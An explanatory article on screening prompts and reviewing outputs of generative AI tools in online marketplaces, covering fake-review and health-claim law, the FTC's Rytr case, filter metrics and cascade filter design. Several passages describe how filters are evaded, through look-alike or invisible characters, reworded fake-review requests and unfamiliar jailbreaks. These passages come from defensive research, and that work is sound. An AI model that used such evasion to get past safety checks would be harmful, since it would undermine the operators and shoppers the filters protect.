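# Filtering prompts and reviewing outputs in generative AI products, with examples from e-commerce

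## How generative AI is used in online shops and where the checks sit

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or video from a user's instruction, or prompt. Online marketplaces such as Amazon, Taobao and JD.com offer it to merchants and shoppers. It drafts product pages, makes advertising pictures, recommends goods and answers customers' questions. It can also produce a fake review, or a claim that a tea cures insomnia. Marketplace operators try to stop such content at two main points. An input filter checks the prompt before the model generates anything, and output review checks the result before the operator shows or publishes it. Both apply a filter policy, the operator's written definition of what it forbids.

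### The main products

Merchants mostly use generative AI as a writing tool. According to Amazon's guide for sellers, a merchant can type a few words, upload a photograph or paste a link to an existing web page, and the tool will draft a title, bullet points and a description. It can also turn a spreadsheet of products into draft listings. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* describes a companion tool, Enhance My Listing, which keeps analysing live pages and proposes changes that the merchant can accept, edit or decline. For advertising, merchants can describe their aim to Creative Studio in conversation, and it drafts storyboards and generates finished video and display campaigns, as GeekWire reported in September 2025.

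Image generators make product pictures, often by placing the item in a new setting. Even small firms make these pictures in large numbers. The manager of a Shanghai sunshade company said his staff used to make about 50 images per person per day and now make 500 (陆, 2026, *AI成跨境电商“数字员工”，平台开始给它立规矩*). Another merchant posted on social media about generating 37,000 product images during a seven-day holiday (楼, 2026, *今年双11“含AI量”很高*). Shoppers have image tools too. Amazon's app now lets a user describe a product, choose among AI-generated pictures and shop for similar items (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Amazon launches AI image generator to narrow search queries*).

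Shopping assistants are chatbots that help people choose and buy products. Amazon says its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in the twelve months before October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). The big Chinese platforms have equivalents. Alibaba has connected its Qwen model to Taobao, and JD.com has an assistant called Dongdong (新华网 [Xinhua's website], 2026, *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”*).

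Merchant service bots answer shoppers on a merchant's behalf. One trader with more than 20 shops told 楼 that AI had cut his need for customer service staff by at least 80%. But a merchant interviewed for 虎嗅网's *电商平台在双11猛推AI，商家却在算另一笔账* (2026) switched off the bots that Taobao and JD.com provide. Although they replied quickly, they often got details wrong, and he had to deal with the consequences.

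Over 200,000 sellers had used Amazon's generative listing tools by June 2024, according to EcommerceBytes' *Over 200,000 Amazon Sellers Have Used Gen-AI Listing Tools* (2024). Amazon put the number above 500,000 in December 2024, and by September 2025 it was 1.3 million, as reported in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Amazon's figures count sellers who have ever tried a tool, so they can only rise. The last figure may cover more than listing tools, since GeekWire applies it to Amazon's generative AI tools in general, including those that draft advertisements.

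Amazon said that independent sellers created more than 12 million listings with generative AI in 2025, in a summary of its annual small business report, which PPC Land (2026) dates to April 30, 2026. That is over 30,000 listings a day on average, far too many for people to read each one closely.

### One request, from prompt to complaint

Suppose a merchant sells chamomile tea and types this into a listing tool: write a description, twenty bags, helps people with insomnia.

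The input filter receives the merchant's prompt and, if the operator supplies it, the merchant's account history. This is the only point where the merchant's aim is recorded in their own words. The phrase "helps people with insomnia" is a health claim, which the law restricts in many places, and the filter can stop the request before the model writes any forbidden text. But the filter can't check the output. If the merchant had typed only "chamomile tea, twenty bags, relaxing", there would have been little reason to block the prompt, whatever the model went on to write.

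During generation, the model draws on the prompt, any standing instructions from the operator, and patterns from its training text, which usually includes a lot of advertising. It may add details that the prompt doesn't contain. Amazon tells sellers that where product details are sparse, its AI "will aim to fill in the blanks", such as colour, style and whether the item needs batteries. Those additions are fairly harmless, but for a tea, the model could plausibly add "organic", "caffeine-free" or "supports restful sleep". A model that has only a short description can't check whether any of these claims is true.

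Output review is the first stage at which a reviewer can see the generated wording and compare it with the product record, which contains verified facts about the item, such as its material, size and certificates. If the record contains no organic certificate, the word "organic" is unsupported, regardless of who or what added it. The comparison is only as reliable as the record, and many small merchants supply very little information. A reviewer also cannot predict what the merchant will do with the draft.

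The merchant then edits the draft and submits it for publication. On Amazon, a seller who uses the generated text agrees that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate, complete and lawful. It is hard to say how much reviewing sellers do. Amazon reports that they accept AI-suggested attributes nearly 90% of the time with minimal or no edits, which could be because the suggestions are nearly always right or because busy merchants approve them without checking.

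The merchant can also type the insomnia claim back in, or paste in copy from an outside chatbot. The sunshade company in the report by 陆 uses ChatGPT alongside the platforms' own tools. A marketplace never receives the prompts that merchants give to such outside services, so its input filter can't check them. The operator therefore has good reason to check the finished page at publication, however the merchant produced it. By then it has the final text, the pictures, the product category and the seller's record together. Amazon says that in 2024 its automated systems scanned billions of attempted changes to product pages every day for signs of abuse, and that it passes some listings to safety and compliance experts for review.

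Amazon's Seller Assistant, a chatbot for merchants, warns sellers when a description inadvertently presents a product as a pesticide, a regulated good that needs extra paperwork. Amazon says the assistant explains the problem, offers several ways to resolve it, and carries one out if the seller approves. Similarly, in the tea case, a stray phrase about insomnia can present a grocery item as a medicine.

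The last check is the buyer's complaint. The buyer has the tea itself, which perhaps nobody earlier in the chain had, and can report that the packet lists black tea among its ingredients or carries no organic seal. Such complaints do reach the platforms. The analyst Zhang Zhouping told 陆 that sellers' overuse of AI to beautify their products had led to goods that did not match their listings and a surge in after-sales complaints. But a complaint arrives after the sale and covers only what a buyer can notice. Someone who drank the tea and still slept badly cannot easily tell whether the seller's claim was false or they would have slept badly anyway.

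A conversation with a shopping assistant involves fewer steps. If a shopper asks whether the tea is safe during pregnancy, the answer appears within seconds. No merchant reads a draft and there is no publication step, so only the input filter and output review can catch a problem before a shopper complains.

### Where bad content comes from

A claim such as "cures insomnia" can reach a product page by different routes, and the route affects which checks could stop it.

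Some merchants want to deceive shoppers. 陆 quotes Zhang on sellers who generate misleading pictures and alter product specifications, and on the use of AI to mass-produce fake reviews and fake purchase videos that push products up the rankings. Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, though it does not say how many AI wrote. An input filter can easily catch a merchant who asks openly for ten five-star reviews. But after a refusal, the merchant has every reason to reword the request, and can learn from each attempt what gets through.

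Shoppers and outsiders misuse the tools as well. A shopper might ask an assistant to write a review of something they never bought. Zhang also describes fraudsters who generate pictures of damaged goods to claim a refund without returning anything. If they use another company's image generator, the marketplace can examine only the picture they upload.

Even when an honest merchant asks for nothing improper, the model can add a claim such as "clinically tested" because such phrases are common in text about health products. An input filter is close to useless here, since the prompt contains nothing wrong. The natural defence is to check the output against the product record, with the merchant's own reading as a backup. Zhang also lists this among the current problems, noting that sellers paste in AI copy without checking it and incur penalties for using banned words.

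Honest mistakes of this sort may well become more common as AI tools spread. Douyin, the Chinese video platform, gives merchants AI for scripts, short videos, livestream support and customer service. *AI重塑电商链条，虚假宣传、内容乱象怎么治* (张, 2026) points out that one-click generation by large numbers of small merchants could spread false advertising further. It also cites the legal scholar Liu Xiaochun, who warns that generative AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a false claim. This matters to an operator because suspending the merchant makes sense if the merchant asked for the false claim, but doesn't address the cause if the operator's own tool invented it. An operator that keeps the prompt with the published text can at least tell these cases apart.

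### Filters and trained refusals

A language model may also decline a request itself, because its developer has trained it on examples and feedback until it tends to refuse certain kinds of instruction. An external filter is separate software that runs before or after the model. It checks text or images and returns a verdict, often with a risk label such as a category or confidence score. Some filters are simple word lists, and others are guard models, which are AI models trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a policy.

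Trained refusals need no extra system, and the model has the whole conversation available when it responds. Their weakness for a shop is that developers aim them mostly at broad dangers, such as help with weapons or fraud. A claim like "Eases anxiety naturally" is ordinary advertising language, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to refuse to write it, even where a regulator would object.

The operator may not control the refusals either. Amazon's Seller Assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude models (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). When a marketplace uses another company's model, the refusals depend on that company's training choices and may change with a new version. The operator can add standing instructions, for example to avoid health claims. These help, but the model can fail to follow them, and they do not by themselves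 produce a score or a record that staff can audit.

A filter lets the operator change a rule in an afternoon, apply different rules to tea and toys, and log every decision. The drawbacks are extra computing, some delay, and a second source of mistaken refusals.

Using a filter together with the model's own refusals can reduce misses, by an amount that depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose a filter misses 20% of forbidden requests, and the model on its own would comply with 30% of them. If the two fail independently, 6% get through (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). If the model would comply with every request the filter misses, 20% get through, the same as with the filter alone. Real systems probably fall in between, since a well-chosen euphemism can get past both.

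### How to measure a filter

Take 100 requests to a listing tool, of which 10 are forbidden under the filter policy and 90 are permitted. A filter flags 12 of them, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Permitted | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of forbidden items that the filter catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden, here 8 of 12, or about 67%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the filter flags, here 4 of 90, or about 4.4%.

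The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 73% here. It stays close to the lower of the two values, so a filter can't get a high score by doing well on only one. A filter that flagged all 100 requests would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 55%, but the F1 score would be only 18%.

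Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is much less useful, because a filter that never flagged anything would get 90 of 100 decisions right, only four fewer than the filter in the table.

Precision also depends on how common forbidden requests are, so a figure measured in a test may not hold in a working shop. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same but only 1 request in 100 is forbidden, then out of 10,000 requests the filter catches 80 of the 100 forbidden ones and wrongly flags 440 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Precision drops from 67% to about 15%.

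## Which promotional content the law forbids and how a rule becomes a filter policy

An operator can measure recall and precision only after deciding which items are forbidden. Consumer law settles most of those decisions for advertising copy. The details differ, but the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all ban invented customer reviews and restrict claims that ordinary goods treat disease.

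### Fake reviews

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A more specific rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for writing to suspected offenders, includes the rule's full text as an attachment. Under the rule, a business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It also may not buy reviews that it knew or should have known were false, or offer rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative. Managers who review their own company's products must disclose the connection. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If the court counted each fake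 review as a separate violation, a hundred of them could bring penalties of more than $5 million.

Ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule, according to guidance from FTC staff, so a shopper who has an assistant invent a review does not break it. The rule covers misstatements about a reviewer's experience but not about their opinion, so it doesn't apply to someone who says they like a blender when they don't. It also doesn't require a shop to check whether reviews it merely hosts are genuine. That exemption doesn't cover reviews the shop features in its own advertising, because they then count as testimonials.

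European law requires more of the shop. Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has expressly banned traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews. It also bans them from stating that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has gone further by requiring traders that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, whether or not they claim the reviews are genuine. The Act also bans reviews that conceal a reward, and services that help traders obtain fake reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

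China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, forbids online businesses from fabricating user reviews. A revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15, 2025, also forbids businesses from organising false reviews on behalf of others.

For more than a year, the FTC did little publicly to enforce its new rule beyond sending warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). The first cases came in spring 2026. In April the FTC acted against TruHeight, a supplement company. On May 11 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as multiple local repair firms while employing no technicians. Its owner and staff allegedly posted five-star reviews for the invented firms and used pictures of real people to make the reviews convincing, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC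 and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

The FTC announced the largest recent settlement on November 24, 2026. The online fast-fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that it misled shoppers about delivery times, reviews and the origin of its cotton. The order forbids Shein from suppressing negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account.

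### Health claims

TruHeight advertised its supplements as making children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that the company lacked "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for this. The agency also challenged its statement that clinical studies had shown the products to work, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Section 5 prohibits unsubstantiated health claims in the United States, as the FTC reminded businesses after the case, so a claim can be unlawful even if nobody has shown it to be false.

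The same case involved several kinds of fake praise. The FTC alleged that employees and vendors had written reviews, and that customers had received free products or discounts for five-star ratings. Automated profiles also posted what the FTC called "software-generated comments" on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Takes TruHeight's Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs* attributes thousands of fabricated reviews to employees or AI chatbots. The FTC's phrase is vaguer, since a simple script could have produced such comments without a language model. ConsumerLab's *TruHeight to Pay $750,000 Over Claims That Supplements Help Children Grow Taller* (2026) reports that TruHeight and its owners must pay $750,000. The full judgment was $4 million, but they could not afford it.

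In some countries, whether a seller may make a health claim about a food depends more on the type of product than on the evidence. EU law forbids sellers to say that a food prevents, treats or cures a human disease, with narrow exceptions. Milder health claims need authorisation in advance. For instance, a seller may say that melatonin helps reduce the time it takes to fall asleep if a portion contains at least 1 milligram. Great Britain kept both rules after leaving the EU. China's Advertising Law allows claims about treating disease only in advertisements for medical services, medicines and medical devices. Other advertisements may not use medical terms that could make the product look like a medicine. Saying that a chamomile tea "helps people with insomnia" would likely break any of these laws. In the United States, the claim could also make the tea an unapproved drug under the Federal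 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### Chinese priorities for AI-made advertising

These Chinese laws apply to advertisements regardless of how they were made. At an e-commerce conference in Jilin on August 29, 2026, Zhang Dezhi, deputy secretary-general of the China Advertising Association, said that supervision would inevitably focus on platform advertising and AI advertising. He represents an industry body, not the regulator, but 张 reports that he named two enforcement priorities for 2026. The first is advertisements that make a bold promise in large type and withdraw it in small print. The second is misleading citation that he called 萝卜坑 ("radish pit"), slang for a job opening written to fit one chosen candidate. In advertising, the term presumably refers to evidence tailored to the claim, such as a "number one" ranking in a category so narrow that only one product qualifies.

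Both practices are older than generative AI. A filter that reads one sentence at a time has trouble detecting them, because every statement in such an advertisement may be true. The reviewer has to compare the headline with the small print, or find out how the advertiser defined the category.

The legal scholar Liu Xiaochun told the same conference that missing AI-content labels were making false advertising harder to identify. She argued for penalties in proportion to fault, different treatment for different types of business, and no blanket bans. The newspaper's own researchers found that some beauty brands were mass-producing vulgar AI advertisements that demeaned women, and that many merchants were using AI to make short dramas that promoted unhealthy attitudes to spending. A filter that looks only for false claims would miss most of this content.

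### The Rytr case

The rules above apply mainly to advertisers. A marketplace that supplies a writing tool also needs to know whether it is legally responsible for what merchants do with it. The FTC took a position on this question in 2024 and reversed it in 2025, in the case of Rytr, a small American company that sells an AI writing assistant.

Rytr offered 43 types of text, including emails, product descriptions and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language and a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts. The tool made up most of the details. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it wrote as a thrilled dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. When a prompt mentioned a roof inspection, it wrote as a roofer who had been a client of the company for over two years.

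Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. Twenty-four of them generated more than 10,000 reviews each. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about 53 an hour. Another generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

In September 2024, the FTC voted three to two to charge Rytr with violating Section 5 in two ways. The main charge was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court decision about a manufacturer that sold falsely labelled woollens to retailers. The retailers knew the labels were false, but shoppers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the retailers the means of fraud.

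The second charge was unfairness. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC argued that fake reviews cause shoppers to waste money and honest competitors to lose sales. Shoppers could not avoid this injury because the reviews looked genuine. The FTC also said that a service generating unlimited false reviews had no legitimate benefit to weigh against the injury. Truth in Advertising (2024) supported the action, pointing out that the service produced a detailed review from a product name alone.

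Rytr settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 16, 2024, barred it for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" reviews or testimonials. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature. The order's wording seems to allow a general writing tool that would produce a review on request, as most chatbots could.

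Two commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented, and the Federal Register (2024) printed their statements. Their best point was that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted, let alone one that had deceived a buyer. Holyoak argued that the agency was treating drafts as finished reviews. Someone who read the invented line about shedding might remember that their own dog now shed more, and write that instead. She also noted that the unlimited plan covered every type of text, so it didn't show that Rytr intended to mass-produce reviews.

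Ferguson objected to the FTC's legal theory because pencils, printers and word processors can all help someone write a false advertisement, yet nobody thinks their makers break the law. Earlier cases had involved products that were deceptive in themselves or had no real use except breaking the law, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. For a product with lawful and unlawful uses, he thought the FTC must at least show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. As an example, he cited a clockmaker that licensed its trademark to a firm it knew was misleading buyers. He also objected on free speech grounds, arguing that the FTC's theory would let it ban Microsoft Word because someone might type a fake review in it.

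Holyoak's dog owner is a believable customer, but her example does little to explain 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. It is hard to imagine an honest purpose for those. Still, the FTC could have searched for some of the reviews online, and finding them would have made its case much stronger.

By December 2025, Ferguson was chairman of the FTC. The agency set the Rytr order aside on December 22, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), and Rytr consented. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. This was the first FTC action to carry out that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

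The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier may answer for a customer's deception:

- It supplies deceptive marketing material.
- It sells a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The agency concluded that its own complaint had established none of these. The usage figures came closest to showing knowledge, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew anyone was using the reviews to deceive people, or even that anyone had published them. The unfairness charge failed too, because the complaint did not adequately allege any injury or show that the tool lacked benefits.

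The FTC continued to act against fake reviews themselves. The template for its warning letters has the same date as its decision to set aside the order against Rytr. Ferguson and Meador, the two commissioners who had set aside that order, applauded staff for their work on the TruHeight case in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). They seem to think the FTC should pursue a business that uses fake reviews, but leave the maker of a general tool alone unless it knows about the deception.

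This offers a marketplace limited reassurance, because the case never reached a court and a later commission could revive the broader theory. Even under the narrower theory, a marketplace is in a weaker position than Rytr was, because it can see both the prompt and the review section where the text would appear. Rytr's customers used their reviews elsewhere. If a marketplace's logs show that a merchant generated 200 customer reviews, and those reviews then appear on the merchant's product pages, the marketplace could hardly claim that it had no reason to know. The UK's ban on services that help traders obtain fake reviews might also cover a tool like Rytr's more directly than Section 5 does.

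### Three kinds of forbidden copy

Some requests are enough to show that the copy would be false whatever the product, such as a merchant's request for ten reviews from imaginary customers. Other claims are wrong only for certain types of product. An approved sleeping pill can be advertised for insomnia in some places, but a tea can't. Many claims are wrong only if they are untrue of the specific product, as when a tea with no certificate is called "certified organic".

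The difference determines how much information a filter needs, and so where in the process it can work.

| Why the copy is forbidden | Example | Input filter | Output review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on its face | Ten reviews by imaginary buyers | Can usually detect it from the prompt alone | Less reliable, since an invented review can read like a real one |
| Wrong for the product class | A tea that treats insomnia | Can detect it if the prompt contains the claim and the filter knows the category | Can detect it from the text and category, even if the model added the claim |
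| Wrong against the facts | An organic certificate the seller doesn't hold | Can detect it only if the prompt contains the claim and the filter has the product record | Can detect it by comparing the text with the product record |

Once a merchant has had someone post an invented review of a kettle, a content reviewer sees only a paragraph of praise. Other signs can then help, such as a burst of reviews within a few hours or reviews that mention the wrong product. FTC staff list both as warning signs that should prompt a business to investigate reviews it has paid for.

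When the legality of a claim depends on the product class, the filter also needs the product's category. Merchants choose the category themselves and can get it wrong. The same capsule might appear under food, supplements or medicine, with different rules for each. The filter needs the country too, since a claim that the EU has authorised may not be lawful elsewhere.

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to verify a factual claim. The FTC alleged that some cotton Shein had described as American came from China, and that some could not be traced to any country. A reviewer could identify the Chinese cotton from a product record if the supplier had filled it in honestly, but would have nothing to compare the claim with for the untraceable cotton. The operator has to decide in advance how to handle missing information, and the safer choice is to treat the claim as unsupported until the merchant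 supplies a document. US law similarly requires sellers to have evidence for health claims before making them.

One sentence can belong in more than one row. A simple filter can flag "Clinically proven to make children taller" in any supplement listing, because the product class warrants attention. Whether the cited study supports the claim is a factual question that probably needs someone who can read a clinical trial.

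### From a rule to a filter policy

A marketplace that wants to apply the American rules on fake and purchased reviews to a writing tool for merchants and shoppers has to rewrite them in terms of what its filter can observe, which is the request, the type of account and perhaps the purchase history. A filter can't tell from a prompt whether a misrepresentation is "material" or what a merchant "should have known". The regulation also defines a consumer review as one that somebody has submitted and a website has published, so a draft inside a writing tool is not yet a review in the legal sense.

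**Definition.** The policy might forbid two types of request:

- A merchant asks for a review, rating or testimonial in a customer's voice, and does not supply a real customer's own words.
- Anyone asks for an offer that rewards people for reviews only if the reviews are favourable, or only if they are unfavourable.

This policy is broader than the law. It would block a merchant who wants sample reviews only to test a page layout and doesn't intend to publish them. The operator might accept that mistake, since placeholder text is easy to find elsewhere.

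The regulation exempts false reviews that result from a business's general invitation to its purchasers to post about their experiences. The policy should explicitly allow these invitations, because a crude filter could easily block any message containing "review" and "five stars". It should also allow shoppers to draft reviews of things they have bought, and merchants to translate genuine reviews or reply to them. The exemption for hosting reviews does not apply here, because the policy governs text that the operator's own tool generates.

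The most useful examples are similar requests that get different decisions, because they show a guard model or a human reviewer exactly where the line is between allowed and forbidden content. The requests below are invented, and the decisions draw on the regulation and the FTC staff guidance.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write 20 five-star reviews of my kettle from different customers | Block | The customers do not exist |
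| Write an email asking everyone who bought the kettle to leave a review | Allow | It is a general invitation to real buyers |
| Offer every buyer 10% off for an honest review | Allow, and advise disclosure of the discount | The reward does not depend on a favourable opinion |
| Offer 10% off for a five-star review | Block, and suggest neutral wording | The reward depends on a favourable opinion |
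| Ask buyers to tell us how much they love the kettle, for 10% off | Block, and suggest neutral wording | The message implies that the review must be favourable |
| Ask only the customers who seemed happy | Warn the merchant | The review rule does not ban this, but the FTC Act might |
| Ask my sister to review my shop | Allow, and include a request to disclose the relationship | Relatives may write reviews if readers can see the connection |
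| Shopper: turn my notes into a review, boils fast, lid sticks | Allow if the shopper bought the kettle | The experience is the shopper's own |

The two discount offers differ by only a few words, but only the first is lawful. Adding a disclosure to the second wouldn't change that, since FTC staff say that paying for five-star reviews breaks the rule even if the reviewers mention the payment. The message about loving the kettle is even harder for a filter to classify because it contains no explicit condition. FTC staff give a similar example, in which a steakhouse offers a coupon to customers who say how much they loved their visit. But a merchant who merely expects a rewarded review to be positive does not break the rule, so the filter must judge only the wording of the offer.

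The operator then ranks violations by severity, based on the likely harm and what they suggest about the merchant. A request for 20 invented reviews is severe because it has almost no honest explanation and could mislead many buyers. Offering a discount for a five-star review is moderate because, although it breaks the same federal rule, many small traders probably don't know that. Inviting only happy customers to leave reviews is minor or uncertain.

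Each level leads to a different response. For invented reviews, the tool could refuse, record the request and prompt staff to check the merchant's existing reviews. For the five-star discount, it could refuse and offer a version that asks for an honest opinion, which gives the merchant a lawful way to get what they probably wanted. A warning is enough for the selective invitation, unless the operator prefers to ban it under its own policy.

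Even when the request is fine, as with the shopper's sticking lid, the tool could add that the kettle is quiet or looks lovely on the counter. A lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit, commenting on the Rytr order in 2024, asked whether the service would still have been objectionable if it had only rephrased what users typed, or asked them for more details of their experience. The policy could therefore allow the tool, when drafting a shopper's review, to rearrange and correct the shopper's notes and ask questions, but not to add facts. Output review can enforce this by comparing the draft with the notes, without needing a product record.

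The table would need changes for other countries. In the UK, a review must not conceal that the writer received a reward, so the advice to disclose the discount would have to become a condition of sending the offer. A marketplace that sells in several countries can keep a version of the policy for each one or apply the strictest version everywhere. The second option is simpler, but it blocks some messages that American merchants could lawfully send.

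## Screening the user's instruction before anything is generated

An input filter applies the filter policy to whatever a merchant or shopper types. Most published designs run several checks in sequence, starting with the least expensive, an arrangement called a cascade. The filter cleans up the text, compares it with lists of forbidden words and patterns, and runs it through a small classifier. It sends only the doubtful cases to a guard model, which is slower and more expensive.

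Operators publish little about their own filters. According to Google's *How to build a Performance Max asset group using generative AI*, its advertising tools have guardrails against "inappropriate or sensitive prompts" and against suggesting ads that break its policies, but the page doesn't explain how they work. Most available measurements of filters come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. This research shows how each kind of check tends to fail, but its accuracy figures may not apply to sales copy.

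Checking the prompt is usually quick. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 filter set-ups and found that most of those that check only the prompt added almost no delay. Some saved time, because a blocked prompt needs no reply. The main exception was a guard model that reasoned at length before each decision.

### Text normalisation

Normalisation converts the raw text to a standard form. It makes all letters lower case, removes invisible characters and replaces the full-width letters that Chinese keyboards can produce with ordinary ones. A single list entry for "insomnia" then matches all these variants of the word.

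Small changes to characters can defeat a filter that does not normalise text first. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) altered about 5,900 test prompts with look-alike characters, typing errors and invisible characters. The F1 score of Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, fell from 70% to 9%. The researchers attribute the drop to its tokeniser, which splits text into pieces and had learned from clean English. Normalisation can easily remove invisible characters, but correcting typing errors without changing correct words is harder.

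Normalisation can also damage ordinary product text. A rule that turns digits into the letters they resemble would scramble "vitamin B12" and "size 10", so the filter should keep the original alongside the cleaned version. Normalisation also doesn't help the filter recognise claims implied in standard characters, such as the sleep claim in "She nods off before she finishes her cup". If the merchant starts from a photograph or a web link, the filter can't check the words in it unless the tool extracts them first.

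### Keyword and pattern lists

The next step compares the cleaned text with a list of keywords and patterns and returns any matches, each with its category. A keyword is a fixed term, such as "insomnia". A pattern describes a form of words, such as a number followed closely by "reviews". These checks take less than a millisecond. Staff can see exactly why a request matched and can add a new term in minutes.

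Keyword lists miss any wording that nobody has added. For example, a user can request fake reviews without using the words "fake" or "review" by typing "Write ten glowing notes from happy customers." A list that includes "insomnia" will also flag innocent requests, such as a description of a novel about insomnia or a label stating that a tea does not treat it.

GuardChain, the filter that Majhi and colleagues built, checks prompts against a list of jailbreak patterns before using a classifier. In a test on 3,196 attacks from sources the system had not learned from, the list caught one. On familiar kinds of prompt, the list was enough to decide about 18% of cases and made the filter faster. But the list and classifier together had an F1 score of 90.9%, compared with 96.8% for the classifier alone, probably because the list blocked harmless prompts before the classifier could assess them.

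For a shop, it seems safer to treat most keyword matches as a reason to check the request more closely. For example, a request about tea that mentions "insomnia" should go to the guard model. Automatic blocking suits only the few terms that have no innocent use in the shop.

### A small classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples to score how likely a request is to be forbidden, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The simple kind in GuardChain counts words and fragments of words, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and combines them into a score. It can learn that "ten", "different names" and "loved it" are suspicious together, though each is harmless alone.

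GuardChain turns the score into one of three decisions:

- Above 0.65, it blocks the prompt.
- Below 0.35, it allows the prompt.
- In between, it sends the prompt to a larger model.

On familiar kinds of prompt, simple classifiers did almost as well as much larger models. The classifier in GuardChain had an F1 score of 96.8% and cost $2.77 per million prompts, compared with 97.4% and $13.54 for a language model with two billion parameters. In the full system, fewer than 2% of familiar prompts needed the last stage.

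The results were very different for unfamiliar attacks, where the pattern list and classifier together missed 2,307 of 3,196, or 72%. Sending the doubtful prompts to the larger model caught 397 of these, leaving 1,910 missed. The larger model missed only about 2.5% of the attacks when it checked every prompt, so nearly all of those 1,910 must never have reached it, because the classifier had labelled them safe with high confidence. The classifier gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training examples, so it can score an unfamiliar attack as safe rather than doubtful.

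The same could happen in a shop whenever a new health fad brings new vocabulary. Widening the band of scores treated as doubtful helps somewhat. When Majhi and colleagues widened it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint, the F1 score on unfamiliar attacks rose from 47.8% to 57.3%, with almost no change on familiar prompts. An operator could also send the guard model a random sample of the requests that the classifier cleared with high confidence. This would show staff what the classifier was missing, though it would catch few forbidden requests directly.

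### A guard model for uncertain cases

The guard model receives the request and, in some designs, the written filter policy. It returns a verdict or a risk label. Because it processes whole sentences, it is more likely to distinguish "this tea treats insomnia" from "this tea is not a treatment for insomnia".

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in the company's own products. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and a slower model then judges it against a detailed policy. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning of this kind took up to 16% of all computing. The company sometimes runs the slower check in the background, so that the user doesn't have to wait, and steps in if the check finds a problem. That would suit a listing tool, where the merchant's draft isn't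 yet public, better than a shopping assistant, where the shopper may have read the answer before the check finishes.

Another way to choose the uncertain cases is to train a separate model, called a router, to recognise hard prompts. In one comparison, *SafeRoute* (2025) used a router to divide prompts between guard models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Recall was 87%, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 92% for the large one. Routing also produced fewer false alarms than using the large model alone and took about half as long.

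The guard model can't correct a mistake on a request it never receives, or check facts without the product record.

### What the tool does with the verdict

The operator has more choices than allowing or refusing a request. These examples are invented.

| Action | Request | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Describe this chamomile tea, twenty bags | An ordinary draft |
| Refuse | Write ten reviews of my tea from different buyers | No draft, and a short reason |
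| Answer safely | Shopper: will this tea cure my insomnia? | The ingredients, a statement that the tea is not a treatment, and advice to ask a pharmacist |
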